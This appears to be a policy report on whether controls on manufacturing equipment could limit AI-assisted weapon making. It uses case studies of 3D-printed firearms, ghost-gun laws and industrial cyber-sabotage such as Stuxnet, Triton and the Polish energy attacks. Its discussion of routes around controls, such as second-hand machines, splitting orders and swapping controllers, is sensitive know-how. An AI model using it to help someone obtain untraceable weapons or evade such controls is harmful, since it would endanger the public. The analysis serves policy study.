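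A filament printer consists mainly of a frame, rails, small motors, a heated nozzle and a circuit board. Volunteers publish open-source designs and firmware for these machines, and Cheng recalls that early low-cost printers required a lot of home assembly. Stevenson reports that parts bring in 11% of China's revenue from printer exports. Most of these parts probably go into repairs and upgrades, but the same trade could supply someone who builds a printer from scratch. A control on complete printers would miss that person, and extending it to small motors and rails would also cover suppliers of office equipment and laboratory instruments.

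Few people have much reason to build a printer while unrestricted finished ones cost $200. More people would build their own if every new printer blocked certain jobs, but buying an old one would be easier. After a private sale, the manufacturer usually has no record of the new owner. At the export rate of early 2026, about seven million a year, printers sold under a new rule would outnumber the roughly 24 million older ones after about three and a half years. That turnover would be quick for a safety standard, such as one meant to reduce house fires, but it would be much less useful against someone who needs only one printer and is willing to look for an old one.

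Some projects do not need a digital machine. With a drill, files and a hand-operated lathe, a skilled person can make many of the parts that a printer or a small mill can, and people can buy these tools without any check on their purpose. But handwork takes skill, and AI helps less with it, so a control that pushed people from printers to manual tools would bring back some of the difficulty that AI and printers had removed. It would mainly stop impulsive or inexperienced people, since a patient person with workshop training would only lose some time.

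### Metal printers

Metal printers are rare enough to track individually. Stevenson counts 760 industrial ones, with an average price above $60,000, among the 3.6 million printers that China exported in the first half of 2026. Owners also need metal powder, inert gas and trained staff. Nothing about a printer is visible from the street, but its manufacturer and powder supplier usually know where it is.

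Production is split between China and the West. CONTEXT lists BLT, Eplus3D, ZRapid Tech and Farsoon, all Chinese, among the leaders by number of powder-melting machines sold in late 2025. EOS of Germany and Nikon SLM Solutions led by revenue because they sell more expensive models. A European or American restriction might still hurt buyers who want the most advanced printers, particularly while supply is short. In July 2026, CONTEXT cited reports that Western demand was exceeding supply. A buyer who could use a simpler machine would have several Chinese companies to choose from, unless the Chinese government joined the restriction.

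It is also hard to link these machines to harm by looking at who buys them. In China, much of the recent demand came from companies that print titanium hinges for folding phones and frames for smartphones. EOS announced that its largest contract to date was with a maker of defence drones. Weapons manufacturers can be lawful customers, so a seller cannot simply refuse them all.

A mill can make many of the same parts, though not those with internal channels. Cheaper printers can also replace more expensive ones. In the first quarter of 2026, shipments of printers priced between $2,500 and $20,000 fell by 22%, while shipments of cheaper ones rose by 39%. CONTEXT attributes much of the decline to buyers who found that a cheaper plastic printer would do. If the same happens with metal printers, a control that applies only above a certain price will cover fewer capable machines each year.

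### Five-axis machine tools

World production of machine tools was worth €76.1 billion in 2025, according to *Marktbericht 2025* (2026), the annual market report of the German machine tool builders' association (VDW). China made 36% of this by value, Germany 13%, Japan 10%, and the United States and Italy about 8% each. Machines that cut metal accounted for €51.7 billion, and China made 32% of those. The totals include machines much simpler than five-axis mills. The best-known builders of five-axis mills include DMG Mori, Mazak, Okuma and Haas.

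The builder or dealer of a new five-axis mill delivers it, and often installs it and trains the staff, so they know at least the first owner and address. Regulators can also measure the machine's capability by how many axes move together and how accurately it positions a tool, and export rules already use thresholds based on such measures. Five-axis machines therefore do better than consumer printers on the first three properties.

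Later movements are harder to follow. Revelation Machinery's second-hand UMC-750 shows that a capable machine can change hands within a few years of its construction. VDW advises caution in interpreting even official trade figures, because foreign builders ship machines to distribution centres in Europe and re-export some of them to neighbouring countries.

A few countries still dominate production, but they have different interests. In 2025, China became the largest exporter of machine tools for the first time, with €8.6 billion against Germany's €7 billion, as VDW (2026) reported in March. German exports, including parts, then fell a further 7% in the first half of 2026, to €3.95 billion (VDW, 2026). VDW describes the machines Chinese builders are bringing to export markets as "good-enough". That leaves room for German and Japanese builders at the top of the market, where the tightest tolerances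 matter, but a project that needs only ordinary accuracy could buy a Chinese machine.

Refusing Chinese customers would also be expensive. German builders exported €1.3 billion of machine tools to China in 2025 and made roughly another €1 billion in their own plants there. China was the largest export market for Japanese builders too, at ¥246.2 billion, according to the trade publication Seisanzai Japan. German export licences do not stop sales of machines built in the Chinese plants, although Germany could still restrict the parts and know-how sent to them. China will probably come to depend less on foreign builders, because its current five-year plan classes machine tools as a core technology and supports their domestic development.

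Five-axis machines have many ordinary uses. According to VDW's breakdown of German production, about 27% goes to mechanical engineering companies, 23% to car makers and their suppliers, and just over a tenth to aerospace. Anyone who wanted to use a machine for harm could pose as a small supplier to one of these industries.

A three-axis mill can do part of a five-axis machine's work with repeated setups or an added rotary table, but some shapes, such as the twisted blades of a pump impeller, are very difficult to cut in repeated setups. Restricting five-axis machines would therefore hinder a demanding project more than a simple one. This is an advantage over restricting consumer printers, because demanding projects are more likely to involve states or large organisations, which can do more damage.

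### Industrial robots

*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (International Federation of Robotics, 2026) puts the world's stock of industrial robots at five million at the end of 2025. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. The United States came second with almost 38,500 and Japan third with about 36,200. Manufacturing as a whole now has 152 robots for every 10,000 employees, according to a later release (International Federation of Robotics, 2026).

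On these figures, a rule on new robots would take effect slowly. The stock grew by 9%, or about 410,000, during the year, so only around 190,000 robots, roughly 4% of the total, went out of service. The International Federation of Robotics expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. If sales rise steadily between those years, a rule on every robot sold from the start of 2026 would cover about 2.9 million by the end of 2029. At the present rate of retirement, more than four million older robots would still be in use.

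Long-established robot makers include Fanuc and Yaskawa of Japan and Kuka of Germany, which the Chinese company Midea owns. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55% of their home market in 2025, or about 195,000 robots, a slightly smaller share than the year before. A group of Western and Japanese companies could therefore monitor much of the trade outside China, but could not stop a Chinese buyer from getting robots.

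The international standard that the federation follows defines an industrial robot as "reprogrammable" and "multipurpose", meaning it is not specific to any one use. A regulator can rate an arm by its reach and payload, but a robot that welds car doors can have the same reach and payload as one that assembles weapons. For a small project, a person's hands can usually replace the arm. A robot cell might be a chokepoint only for an AI system that could not hire people.

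### Contract manufacturers

Contract manufacturers can inspect each order and refuse it, so they know more about a particular job than any machine seller does. The government does not have that information unless the manufacturers report it.

The number of manufacturers makes control difficult. *Incodema3D Buys 14 Metal EOS Systems* (Peels, 2026) describes a company in Freeville, New York, that became one of the world's largest operators of metal 3D printers with that purchase. If buying 14 printers can do that, most metal printing firms must be small. Plastic printing is even easier to enter, since anyone with a few cheap printers can start taking orders. CONTEXT reports that "print farms", businesses that run large numbers of these printers, increasingly drive demand for consumer machines from China to the United States.

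A customer refused by one manufacturer can try another, or split the parts among several so that none sees the whole device. Companies that synthesise DNA to order face a similar problem. Manufacturers could share information about refused orders, but they are often competitors and have promised their customers confidentiality. There is also no useful unit for measuring the scale of the trade, since an order for a thousand harmless brackets may be larger than an order for one dangerous part.

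### Precision components and service contracts

Governments can control advanced chips largely because the rest of the supply chain depends on a single supplier, ASML. If manufacturing machines depended on a similar supplier, governments could monitor one component instead of general-purpose machines. The main candidates for that component are controllers, lasers and precision drives.

A controller is the computer that coordinates a machine's axes. Fanuc and Mitsubishi Electric of Japan and Siemens and Heidenhain of Germany supply controllers to many machine tool builders, while some builders, including Haas, make their own. Controllers are attractive to a regulator because every CNC machine needs one and they can record or block jobs. However, China has its own manufacturers, such as Huazhong CNC, and the free program LinuxCNC can control a five-axis machine from an ordinary computer. Workshops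 also routinely fit new controllers to old machines.

Metal powder printers need powerful, finely focused lasers. IPG Photonics of the United States and Trumpf of Germany are leading suppliers, but Raycus and other Chinese companies sell similar lasers, mainly for cutting and welding sheet metal. Requiring a licence for each laser would mostly burden ordinary metalworking shops.

For robots, the strongest candidate is the precision reducer, which Epoch AI identified as a scarce part for humanoids. Two Japanese companies, Nabtesco and Harmonic Drive Systems, have long led this market, and building a reducer that stays accurate for years is difficult. A restriction could delay a country trying to expand robot production quickly, but only while Chinese suppliers such as Leaderdrive fell short in quality or volume. The shortage gives those suppliers a strong commercial reason to improve.

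None of these components has a sole supplier comparable to ASML. Controls on them would most affect a state that wanted to build many advanced machines and still needed foreign parts. They would have almost no effect on a person or company that bought a finished machine, because the controller, lasers and drives are already installed.

Service contracts could help control machines after they are sold. An expensive mill or metal printer needs calibration, spare parts and software updates, and often a visit from the manufacturer's engineers. The engineers would notice if the machine had been moved to another building or was doing work that did not match the owner's stated business, and the manufacturer could then refuse to service it. This applies to some machines already in use as well as new ones, and it affects few hobbyists, who rarely have such contracts.

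Withdrawing service works slowly, however. A mill can keep running after its service contract ends, and many can run without an internet connection, so the builder may have no way to switch one off. Independent engineers repair common models, and dismantled machines supply spare parts. Losing service would be a serious problem for a factory that had to hold fine tolerances for months, but a workshop that needed only a handful of parts could finish them before the next calibration was due.

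## What 3D-printed firearms show

Printed firearms are the longest-running test of what happens when the design for a restricted object is free and a cheap machine can make much of it. If those two conditions were enough to cause widespread harm, it should have appeared first with guns, because they are simple, many people want them, and the law makes them hard to buy in much of the world. People have been able to download designs since 2013. Some harm has followed, but later and on a smaller scale than early commentators predicted.

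### The Liberator and the Halle attack

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, an American group that develops open-source gun designs, published the files for the Liberator, a pistol made almost entirely of printed plastic. *Printing Terror*, a 2024 study of right-wing extremists and printed guns, reports more than 100,000 downloads in two days. Two British journalists printed the parts and carried them onto a Eurostar train, and an Israeli television crew took an assembled Liberator into the country's parliament. Politicians and newspapers warned of hijackings and assassinations.

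They had some reason to worry. *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism* reports that police forces that test-fired the pistol judged it potentially lethal despite its limitations. In 2021, investigators in Wisconsin seized a working plastic pistol that a metal detector had missed, according to *Privately Made Firearms*, by ATF, the US federal bureau that regulates firearms. But guns made almost wholly of plastic are less reliable and wear out sooner than ordinary ones, and downloading a file takes far less commitment than building a weapon. As of June 2024, *Printing Terror* reported no known hijacking or high-profile political assassination with a printed gun.

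In October 2019 a far-right gunman tried to force his way into a synagogue in Halle, Germany. When he failed, he killed a passer-by and then a person in a Turkish restaurant. Five of his six firearms were homemade, and he had written that he wanted to show that improvised guns were viable. The homemade guns malfunctioned repeatedly, according to GNET (2022), a research network that studies extremists' use of technology.

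The printer contributed little to the Halle synagogue attack, and the gunman could probably have carried out much the same attack without it. His guns were mostly steel, aluminium and wood, and HSToday quotes German law enforcement as saying that only "some non-essential parts" were printed. The Independent found that he took just one plastic weapon with him. The IRA and its loyalist opponents made their own guns decades earlier, so *Halle, Germany, Synagogue Attack* is wrong to call this apparently the first time a terrorist had used homemade firearms. It does seem to have been the first terrorist attack with partly printed ones.

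### The FGC-9 in Myanmar and Europe

The FGC-9, a semi-automatic carbine that appeared in 2020, dealt with the Liberator's main weakness by using metal for the parts under the most stress. About a fifth of the gun is metal. Its designer, who worked under a pseudonym, wrote the instructions for people outside the United States, where ready-made gun parts are much harder to buy.

Resistance fighters in Myanmar began using 3D-printed guns after the army seized power in 2021. They had few other sources of weapons, and printed guns seem to have mattered most early in the war, before the fighters could capture or buy better ones. Chechen fighters, who had no printers, had used homemade submachine guns in the same way, to ambush soldiers and take their factory-made weapons.

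In Europe, the FGC-9 has turned up mainly in police raids. The Conversation's *Gun control is dead and we killed it* describes three men who in 2023 became the first people in Britain convicted of trying to supply printed firearms to other criminals. They were sentenced to a total of 37 years. The same year, police in Finland announced that a four-man far-right cell had printed firearms and planned racist attacks. GNET notes that the cell had also converted a gas gun into a firearm.

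*Printing Terror* counts 35 incidents worldwide between January 2017 and June 2024 that involved right-wing extremists and 3D-printed guns. The annual number rose from four in 2020 to 11 in 2023. In 22 incidents someone tried to make or acquire a gun, and in 12 they had only the design files. Britain had nine incidents, more than any other country. Its strict gun laws may push extremists towards printing, but the count also depends partly on what the law forbids and where police look. British prosecutors can charge people under terrorism law for possessing the files, and one man convicted of terrorism offences in Britain had never managed to make anything resembling a firearm.

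Printing is only one of the ways extremists arm themselves. *Buy It, Steal It, Print It*, by Pauwels and Herbach, covers 118 cases of right-wing extremists acquiring firearms in Europe between 2019 and 2024. Some owned guns legally, some used the black market, and some stole from the police or the military. GNET concluded in 2022 that printing was "not a shortcut", because it still took considerable time and effort.

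### The killing of Brian Thompson

On December 4, 2024, Luigi Mangione shot and killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, outside a hotel in New York. In August 2026, he pleaded guilty to federal stalking charges and told the court he had made the gun with the aid of a 3D printer (Associated Press, *Luigi Mangione pleads guilty to federal stalking charges*, 2026). His federal sentencing is set for December 18 (Miller, *Luigi Mangione returns to court this month*, 2026). He also faces a state murder charge, which his lawyers want the court to dismiss because it concerns the same killing.

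One person, with no organisation behind him, made a gun that worked well enough for a targeted killing, which is close to what people had feared in 2013. The case is much weaker evidence that Mangione needed a printer, because he may well have been able to buy a gun legally. In that case, printing gave him a weapon with no serial number or sales record, and police still arrested him five days later. His federal conviction is for stalking, because the judge had dismissed the federal murder and firearms charges.

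### Conversion devices and recent prosecutions

A conversion device is a small part that makes a semi-automatic gun fire automatically. US law treats the part alone as a machine gun. Printing suits conversion devices better than whole guns because the customer already owns a factory-made gun and needs only the illegal part.

Timothy Watson of West Virginia sold more than 600 printed conversion devices online before his arrest in 2020. One of his customers, Steven Carrillo, killed two people that year in ambushes on security and police officers in California, though court documents do not show whether he used the device. A single printer can supply hundreds of people, so a control that stopped 99 of every 100 would-be makers could still leave the market well supplied if it missed a seller like Watson.

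Police traced 658 of these devices through ATF in 2019, 148 in 2020 and 5,816 in 2023. ATF attributes the increase to more devices and to officers getting better at recognising them. ATF does not separate printed devices from those imported or made in other ways. Recoveries of the type that fits Glock pistols rose seven-fold between 2020 and 2024 in 17 cities that supplied five years of figures to Everytown (2025), an American gun control group.

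Dozens of American cases in the first half of 2026 involved making or distributing printed guns, according to States Newsroom's *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms*. Officials in New York linked one alleged dealer to at least eight shootings in New Jersey. In Maryland, two high school students brought guns to school, and police found that they had a printer and several firearms at home. The Maryland case fits the chokepoint argument better than the Thompson killing, because a licensed dealer could not legally have sold the students a handgun.

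Some cases that involve 3D printers are weak evidence about printed guns. Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan and Everytown for Gun Safety Announce Legislation* cites a raid in Santa Rosa, California, in which police seized three printers and 167 firearms. But 150 of those guns had obliterated serial numbers. Home-printed guns normally have no serial numbers, so most of the seized guns were probably factory-made.

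### What the recovery figures count

The most quoted figure is ATF's count of privately made guns, which rose from about 1,600 in 2017 to nearly 27,500 in 2023. It covers all "ghost guns" (privately made firearms without serial numbers), whether printed, milled or assembled from a kit, as well as conversion devices.

| Source | Place and period | Change | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATF | United States, 2017 to 2023 | 1,629 to 27,490 | Suspected privately made guns of all kinds that police submitted for tracing |
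| ATF | United States, 2019 to 2023 | 658 to 5,816 | Conversion devices, printed or not |
| Everytown | 20 cities, 2020 to 2024 | 32 to 325 | Printed guns |
| Everytown | New York City, 2023 to 2024 | 33 to 123 | Printed guns |
| California Office of Gun Violence Prevention | California, 2021 to 2025 | Down 37% | Ghost guns of all kinds |

No one can work out the number of printed guns from the federal total. At first, the total was mostly pistols made from kits, and ATF improved its system for reporting printed guns only in August 2024. Part of the growth comes from police learning to identify these weapons. The total also omits many ghost guns that police find but never submit. ATF's categories are not fully consistent either. Its breakdown by type lists 6,296 machine guns, machine-gun parts and conversion devices combined for 2022 and 2023, but its separate count of conversion devices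 alone is 8,740 for the same years.

The federal figures also show that this category is still small. Growth in the total had slowed to 1% by 2023. Everytown (2026) calculates that privately made guns were 4% of the crime guns police traced from 2017 to 2023. About 6% of the privately made guns were linked to a homicide, attempted homicide or other violent crime. Many of the rest came from cases of illegal possession.

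Everytown's city figures are the best available on printed guns specifically. The group campaigns for controls on printers, but its numbers come from police departments. WYSU's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025) notes that printed guns were still a small share of the total. Everytown's wider dataset, from about 50 cities, averages about 70,000 crime guns a year. Even if the 20 cities that track printed guns recovered only a third of those guns, printed guns would have made up about 1.4% of their recoveries in 2024.

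The growth rate is more worrying than the level. In The Daily Record's *Gun safety advocates warn of surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons in US* (2025), an Everytown official compares the trend with the early years of kit guns. The figures support that comparison reasonably well. Printed guns increased about ten-fold in four years in the 20 cities, and the federal count of privately made guns increased almost twelve-fold between 2017 and 2021. But the count of printed guns started at just 32, so its rise could reflect a few active sellers, or a few police departments that had started looking for them.

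### Serial numbers for kits

The strongest evidence that any intervention changed behaviour concerns gun kits rather than 3D printers. Each kit contained a nearly finished gun that the buyer completed at home. Sellers maintained that the kits were not yet firearms, so they ran no background checks and kept no sales records. One company sold more than 200,000 kits into California between 2017 and 2023, according to the California Office of Gun Violence Prevention's *A Strategic Plan to Sustain California's Record Progress Against Gun Violence* (2026).

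Police in California recovered 589% more ghost guns in 2021 than in 2019. Recoveries then fell every year, and by 2025 they were 37% lower than in 2021, though still more than four times the 2019 level. Recoveries of guns with serial numbers fell by only 2% from 2021 to 2025. A general decline in crime or police activity should have reduced recoveries of both kinds of gun, so something specific to ghost guns must explain most of the difference.

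Several things changed at nearly the same time. California's main reforms took effect in June 2022. In August 2022 a federal rule began to treat many kits as firearms, so sellers had to add serial numbers and run background checks. State and local governments also sued kit companies, and Polymer80, once the largest of them, closed in 2024. A California official quoted by Piedmont Exedra said it was "no coincidence" that ghost guns declined after the state's reforms.

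That is plausible, but the timing alone can't show which measure caused the decline. The federal rule covered the whole country, yet the national count rose slightly in 2023 while California's fell. If the two sets of records are comparable, the count outside California must have risen, which suggests that the state's own laws and lawsuits made a difference. But police elsewhere were still learning to identify ghost guns, which would have raised their numbers in any case. Some of the decline was probably national, because recoveries of Polymer80 guns also fell by 43% between 2022 and 2024 in Everytown's data from cities in 27 states.

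The Supreme Court upheld the federal rule in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. Farrar's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* explains the Court's reasoning that the word "weapon" can describe an unfinished object when its intended function is clear. The ruling came about three years after recoveries in California began to fall, so it cannot have started the decline. The rule has little bearing on people who print guns at home, because they don't buy kits.

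California's count includes printed guns, and shops kept selling printers without restriction throughout this period. If most people who wanted a kit had switched to printing, the total would not have fallen by more than a third. Many of them evidently wanted a ghost gun only while it was easy to get, which seriously weakens the common objection that criminals will always find another route.

The evidence has two weaknesses. Some ghost guns carry counterfeit serial numbers, which can lead police to record them as factory-made, so the true fall may be smaller than recorded. The California office also says the ghost gun industry is moving quickly towards products for printing and CNC milling, so substitution may take longer to appear in the figures.

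Kits were also much easier to regulate than printers. A few companies sold them openly, and a nearly finished pistol has hardly any use except as a pistol. Printers have many harmless uses, so the success of rules on kits is weak evidence that a rule on printers would work as well.

### Laws on making guns and sharing files

Six states passed laws in the first half of 2026 that restrict making ghost guns or sharing the files for them.

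| State | What the 2026 law restricts |
|---|---|
| Maine | Selling guns without serial numbers; all privately made guns must have one |
| New Jersey | Possessing instructions for printing guns without a licence |
| Washington | Using printers or CNC mills to make certain firearms and conversion devices, and the files for them |
| Virginia | Making, selling or possessing guns without serial numbers, including unfinished ones |
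| Colorado | Using printers and similar machines to make guns, unfinished parts, large magazines and rapid-fire devices |
| New York | Making ghost guns or major gun components; distributing gun-printing code without the required licences |

Eleven states now generally prohibit printed guns and six more require them to have serial numbers, according to Everytown figures that Lieb reports. Separate laws in New York and California target the printers themselves.

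It is too early to know whether the 2026 laws work, because Everytown's city data stop in 2024 and California's in 2025. A simple comparison between states would mislead, because printed guns have spread fastest in places with the strictest gun laws. David Pucino of the Giffords Law Center, a group that supports gun control, told WYSU that printing has been less significant where guns are easier to obtain. Strict laws on ordinary guns may encourage printing, and a rise in printing may lead legislators to pass more laws. Either would link strict laws with more printed guns, even if bans on printing worked well. A fairer test would compare the change in cities after a ban with the change in similar cities that had none, using counts that separate printed guns from kits.

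A ban on making guns gives police a reason to act before anyone is shot. It does not physically stop people from making them, so it relies on deterrence or on someone noticing the activity. William Sack of the Second Amendment Foundation, which brings lawsuits for gun owners, argues that states should punish violent crime more firmly instead. Farrar responds to similar objections by arguing that laws have often changed behaviour by removing the easy option, and California's experience with kits supports her argument.

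Laws on files allow police to step in even earlier, as they did in the 12 extremist cases in which suspects had files but no gun. Those cases do not show how many of the suspects would have made a weapon. File laws also put journalists and researchers who study printed guns at legal risk. Gun rights groups argue that the laws violate free speech, a question at the centre of Defense Distributed's long litigation.

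Another California law will require background checks and sales records for gun barrels, which people commonly buy to finish a printed gun. This law is more like the kit rule than a rule on printers is, because barrels and kits both have little use outside guns.

### Removing files and ordinary policing

Companies can also take gun files down voluntarily. In 2025, Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, urged printer manufacturers and design websites to act. One digital design company later agreed to remove some gun files, according to TechYes' *The Luigi Mangione legal saga* (2026).

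No one appears to have measured the effect of such removals, but it is probably small. *Printing Terror* cites a study that found more than 2,100 plans for printed guns readily available online. Taking files off a popular website may stop a curious teenager from coming across them, but a determined person will look elsewhere. Removing people from forums might achieve more, because experienced hobbyists there can explain why a print failed, which is help that the files don't provide. GNET found that at least one extremist had joined the leading gun-printing forum to get advice, apparently without the moderators realising.

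Police work accounts for many of the known arrests. In the Wisconsin case, investigators were looking into a convicted felon who made guns in his basement and traded them for methamphetamine. In Ohio, police monitoring extremism among current and former National Guard members found two men who made and sold guns. Neither investigation required controls on printers. Sellers are fairly easy to catch because they have to deal with customers, and many also commit other crimes. Someone who makes one gun and tells nobody gives police much less to find, as the Thompson killing shows.

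Police recover more ghost guns when they investigate them more actively, so a rising count can reflect better policing as well as a growing problem. No one knows whether arrests have reduced the number of printed guns in circulation.

### AI help and more difficult weapons

Most of this history happened before AI could help much. The Liberator, the Halle attack and the first FGC-9 all came before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Volunteers designed the guns, tested them and answered beginners' questions. So open designs and cheap machines were enough to cause some harm without AI.

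However, AI could replace the forum. A chatbot can help with a failed print at any hour, and no other hobbyist sees the conversation.

The gun cases may also understate how much AI could help with less familiar objects. Hobbyists spent the seven years between the Liberator and the FGC-9 building and testing one design after another. A weapon that no hobbyist community has worked on lacks such a stock of proven designs, so the uplift from AI would be larger. Testing would still require time and materials and carry some risk of injury.

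In other respects the example of guns exaggerates the danger, because guns are easy to make. *Printing Terror* describes firearms as "straightforward technologies". The Polish resistance built submachine guns in an underground workshop in Warsaw during the Second World War. In New South Wales in 2014, when printed guns were still a novelty, homemade firearms made up at least 10% of the guns police confiscated in serious crime investigations. Printing has reduced the skill and cost involved, but people were already making guns without it.

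People who printed guns also depended on things they could not print. The more reliable designs needed metal parts, and every gun needs ammunition, for which California has required background checks since 2019. Many of the weapons that people fear most require scarce materials, precise components or dangerous handling. Someone trying to make one of these with a printer and a good AI-written design would have much more left to do than someone making a gun, and would need more suppliers, who might notice.

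Factory-made guns are so common in the United States that people seldom need a printer to get one, so the American figures are a poor guide to objects that nobody sells. Britain is a closer comparison because guns are hard to buy there. Three of the nine British extremist cases involved only digital files, and in at least one of the other six, the man never produced a working weapon.

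## What industrial sabotage shows

Someone who breaks into a factory's computers can misuse its machines without buying any, so neither sales restrictions nor sellers' checks on buyers would stop them. If breaking in is easy, the chokepoint argument has a gap, because a government with a record of every printer and mill sale might still not know who controls the machines.

An intruder could damage the plant, secretly make its products defective, or use it to make a new product. These differ greatly in difficulty. Damage only requires something to go badly wrong. A secret defect has to pass inspection and still cause a failure later. To make a new product, the intruder needs the plant to do the job properly and then has to collect the result. Nearly all publicly known cases are of damage.

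### Stuxnet, Triton and two steelworks

| Incident | Target | Access | Physical effect | Likely actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran | Malware, probably carried in on removable drives | Perhaps 1,000 centrifuges ruined | United States and Israel |
| Steel mill, reported in 2014 | Undisclosed mill in Germany | Through the office network | Serious damage around a blast furnace | Unknown |
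| Triton, 2017 | Petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia | Remote intrusion into the safety system | Two emergency shutdowns | Russian state research institute |
| Khuzestan Steel, 2022 | Steelworks in Iran | Not public | Production halted, apparently after a fire | Predatory Sparrow, a group often linked to Israel |
| Polish energy attacks, 2025 | Wind and solar farms, two heat and power plants, a manufacturer | Poorly secured remote-access equipment | Remote control of the farms lost; one turbine stopped | Hackers linked to the Russian state |
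| Supermarket refrigeration, 2026 | About 700 shops in France | Controllers exposed to the internet | Refrigeration disrupted | Disputed |

Stuxnet is the best understood of these attacks because the malware spread beyond Natanz and security researchers analyzed it. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. According to international inspectors' records, Iran took about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of service around the end of 2009, although that model also broke down often without sabotage. Journalists citing unnamed officials attributed the operation to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged it. The developers reportedly tested the malware on centrifuges of the same type, which hardly anyone but a state could have obtained.

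Much less is known about the German steel mill. PBS's *Cyber Attack on German Steel Mill Leads to ‘Massive’ Real World Damage* reports that the mill lost control of its blast furnace and that no injuries were reported. Every account goes back to a short passage in a report by BSI, the German government's office for information security. *German Steel Mill Cyber Attack* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2014) takes the details of its case study from that passage. According to De Tomas Colatin's *Steel mill in Germany (2014)*, the government never disclosed the extent of the damage. BSI described the attackers as knowledgeable about industrial controls and steel production as well as office computers. No one has established publicly whether they meant to wreck the furnace.

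Large accidents like this are rare partly because plants have several layers of protection. Waterfall Security (2014), which sells industrial security products, lists physical safety systems, computerised safety systems and separate systems that protect the equipment. The Triton attackers targeted a computerised safety system, which shuts a plant down when conditions become dangerous. SecurityWeek reports that Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, called Triton "the first piece of malware specifically designed to kill people".

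Triton's only known physical effect was two safe shutdowns of the plant. Investigators generally think the intruders triggered them by mistake. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) names a Russian institute, TsNIIKhM, as responsible. According to SecurityWeek, American prosecutors charged one of its employees, Evgeny Gladkikh, over the two shutdowns. The indictment gives this attribution more support than most, but no court has tested the charges.

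The evidence for the fire at Khuzestan Steel comes mainly from the attackers. BBC's *Predatory Sparrow* describes a video released by the group in which workers leave part of the plant before a machine starts spewing molten steel. *Cyberattack Forces Iran Steel Company to Halt Production* (Debre, 2022) reports that the company admitted stopping production, but that its chief executive denied any damage that would affect customers. Both accounts could be true, since a steelworks can still be able to restart after a fire that looks dramatic on camera.

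### The attacks on Poland's energy system

On December 29, 2025, during snowstorms, intruders attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. In its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, CERT Polska, one of Poland's national computer emergency teams, compares the attacks to arson. The intruders disabled controllers at the farms, and the grid companies lost contact with the sites. In some cases the intruders used corrupted firmware, which a signature check might have stopped if it had been enabled. The farms kept generating electricity, and CERT Polska calculates that losing all 30 would not have destabilised the national grid.

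At the large heating plant, security software stopped malware that was overwriting files on more than 100 computers. The intruders had spent months inside the network and were particularly interested in its industrial controls.

The attackers did more physical harm at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how they stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Operators restored the controllers from backups, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. Contractors had been doing maintenance at the time, so the plant first assumed one of them had made a mistake. CERT Polska suspected an attack only because it knew about the others, and it then needed more than three months to work out what had happened.

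The intruders also attacked a manufacturing company, apparently because its security was weak rather than because of what it made. They tried to destroy its files, and they copied emails and documents from some of the organisations they had entered. CERT Polska does not report that they tried to operate any production machines.

The evidence is unusually good because investigators recovered logs and examined damaged devices, and two equipment makers independently confirmed parts of the account. Experts still disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska linked the servers and routers used in the attack to the group Static Tundra. The Hacker News (2026) notes that this group has ties to Russia's Federal Security Service, and that the security companies ESET and Dragos had attributed the attack with moderate confidence to a different group.

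### Freezers, water pumps and small factories

Other recent attackers have needed much less skill. Meduza's *Russia-linked hackers are exploiting poorly secured industrial systems* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, describes an attack on the waterworks of the Danish village of Tureby in December 2024. The intruders cut off water to 450 homes, and a surge in pressure the next day burst underground pipes. The head of the local water committee admitted that the committee had bought a cheap control system and that the password was 1234. In the same year, hackers switched off the refrigeration at a meatpacking plant near Los Angeles. About 900 kilograms of meat spoiled, and an ammonia leak forced workers to leave.

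One incident involved production equipment directly. At a factory in Catalonia, machines for making transformers malfunctioned and a fire broke out. NV's article based on the same investigation is headlined *Low-skill pro-Russian hackers sabotage Western plants, water utilities* (2026). Some of the attackers belong to groups that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence.

In October 2026, an attack disrupted refrigeration at about 700 French supermarkets, according to *French Supermarket Cyberattack Exposes Potential Risks for U.S. Grocers* (Bosch, 2026). *Russian hackers claim responsibility for attacks on European refrigeration systems* (Okunytė, 2026) reports that such attacks sent freezers to 50°C and that 13,000 European systems were still vulnerable a month later. Pro-Russian groups claimed responsibility, but *Europe's cyber sabotage outpaces its defences* (YAC News,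 2026) reports that France blames Iran. The claims of responsibility are weak evidence, because a group that wants attention has reason to claim an attack it did not carry out.

These incidents seem to be getting more common. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports on a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, which found that a third of organisations with industrial control systems had suffered an incident. SANS also recorded its largest increase in a single year. Better detection may explain part of the increase, and an incident need not involve physical damage.

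Hardly any of the equipment in these cases was built for flexible manufacturing. Pumps, freezers and furnaces run continuously, and an intruder can cause harm by changing one setting or switching them off. Stopping a milling machine mostly just costs its owner money. An intruder could crash the cutter into the workpiece, or endanger someone standing inside a robot's guarded area, but most of the damage would stay within the workshop.

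### A propeller that broke in flight

Researchers have shown that an attacker can hide a defect in a manufactured part. In *dr0wned* (2016), Belikovetsky and colleagues broke into a computer connected to a 3D printer and altered the design file for a small four-rotor drone's propeller. The printed propeller looked normal but was weaker than it should have been. When they flew the drone, the propeller broke within about two minutes and the drone crashed. *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020) explains that the change shortened the propeller's fatigue life, the time it can withstand repeated stress.

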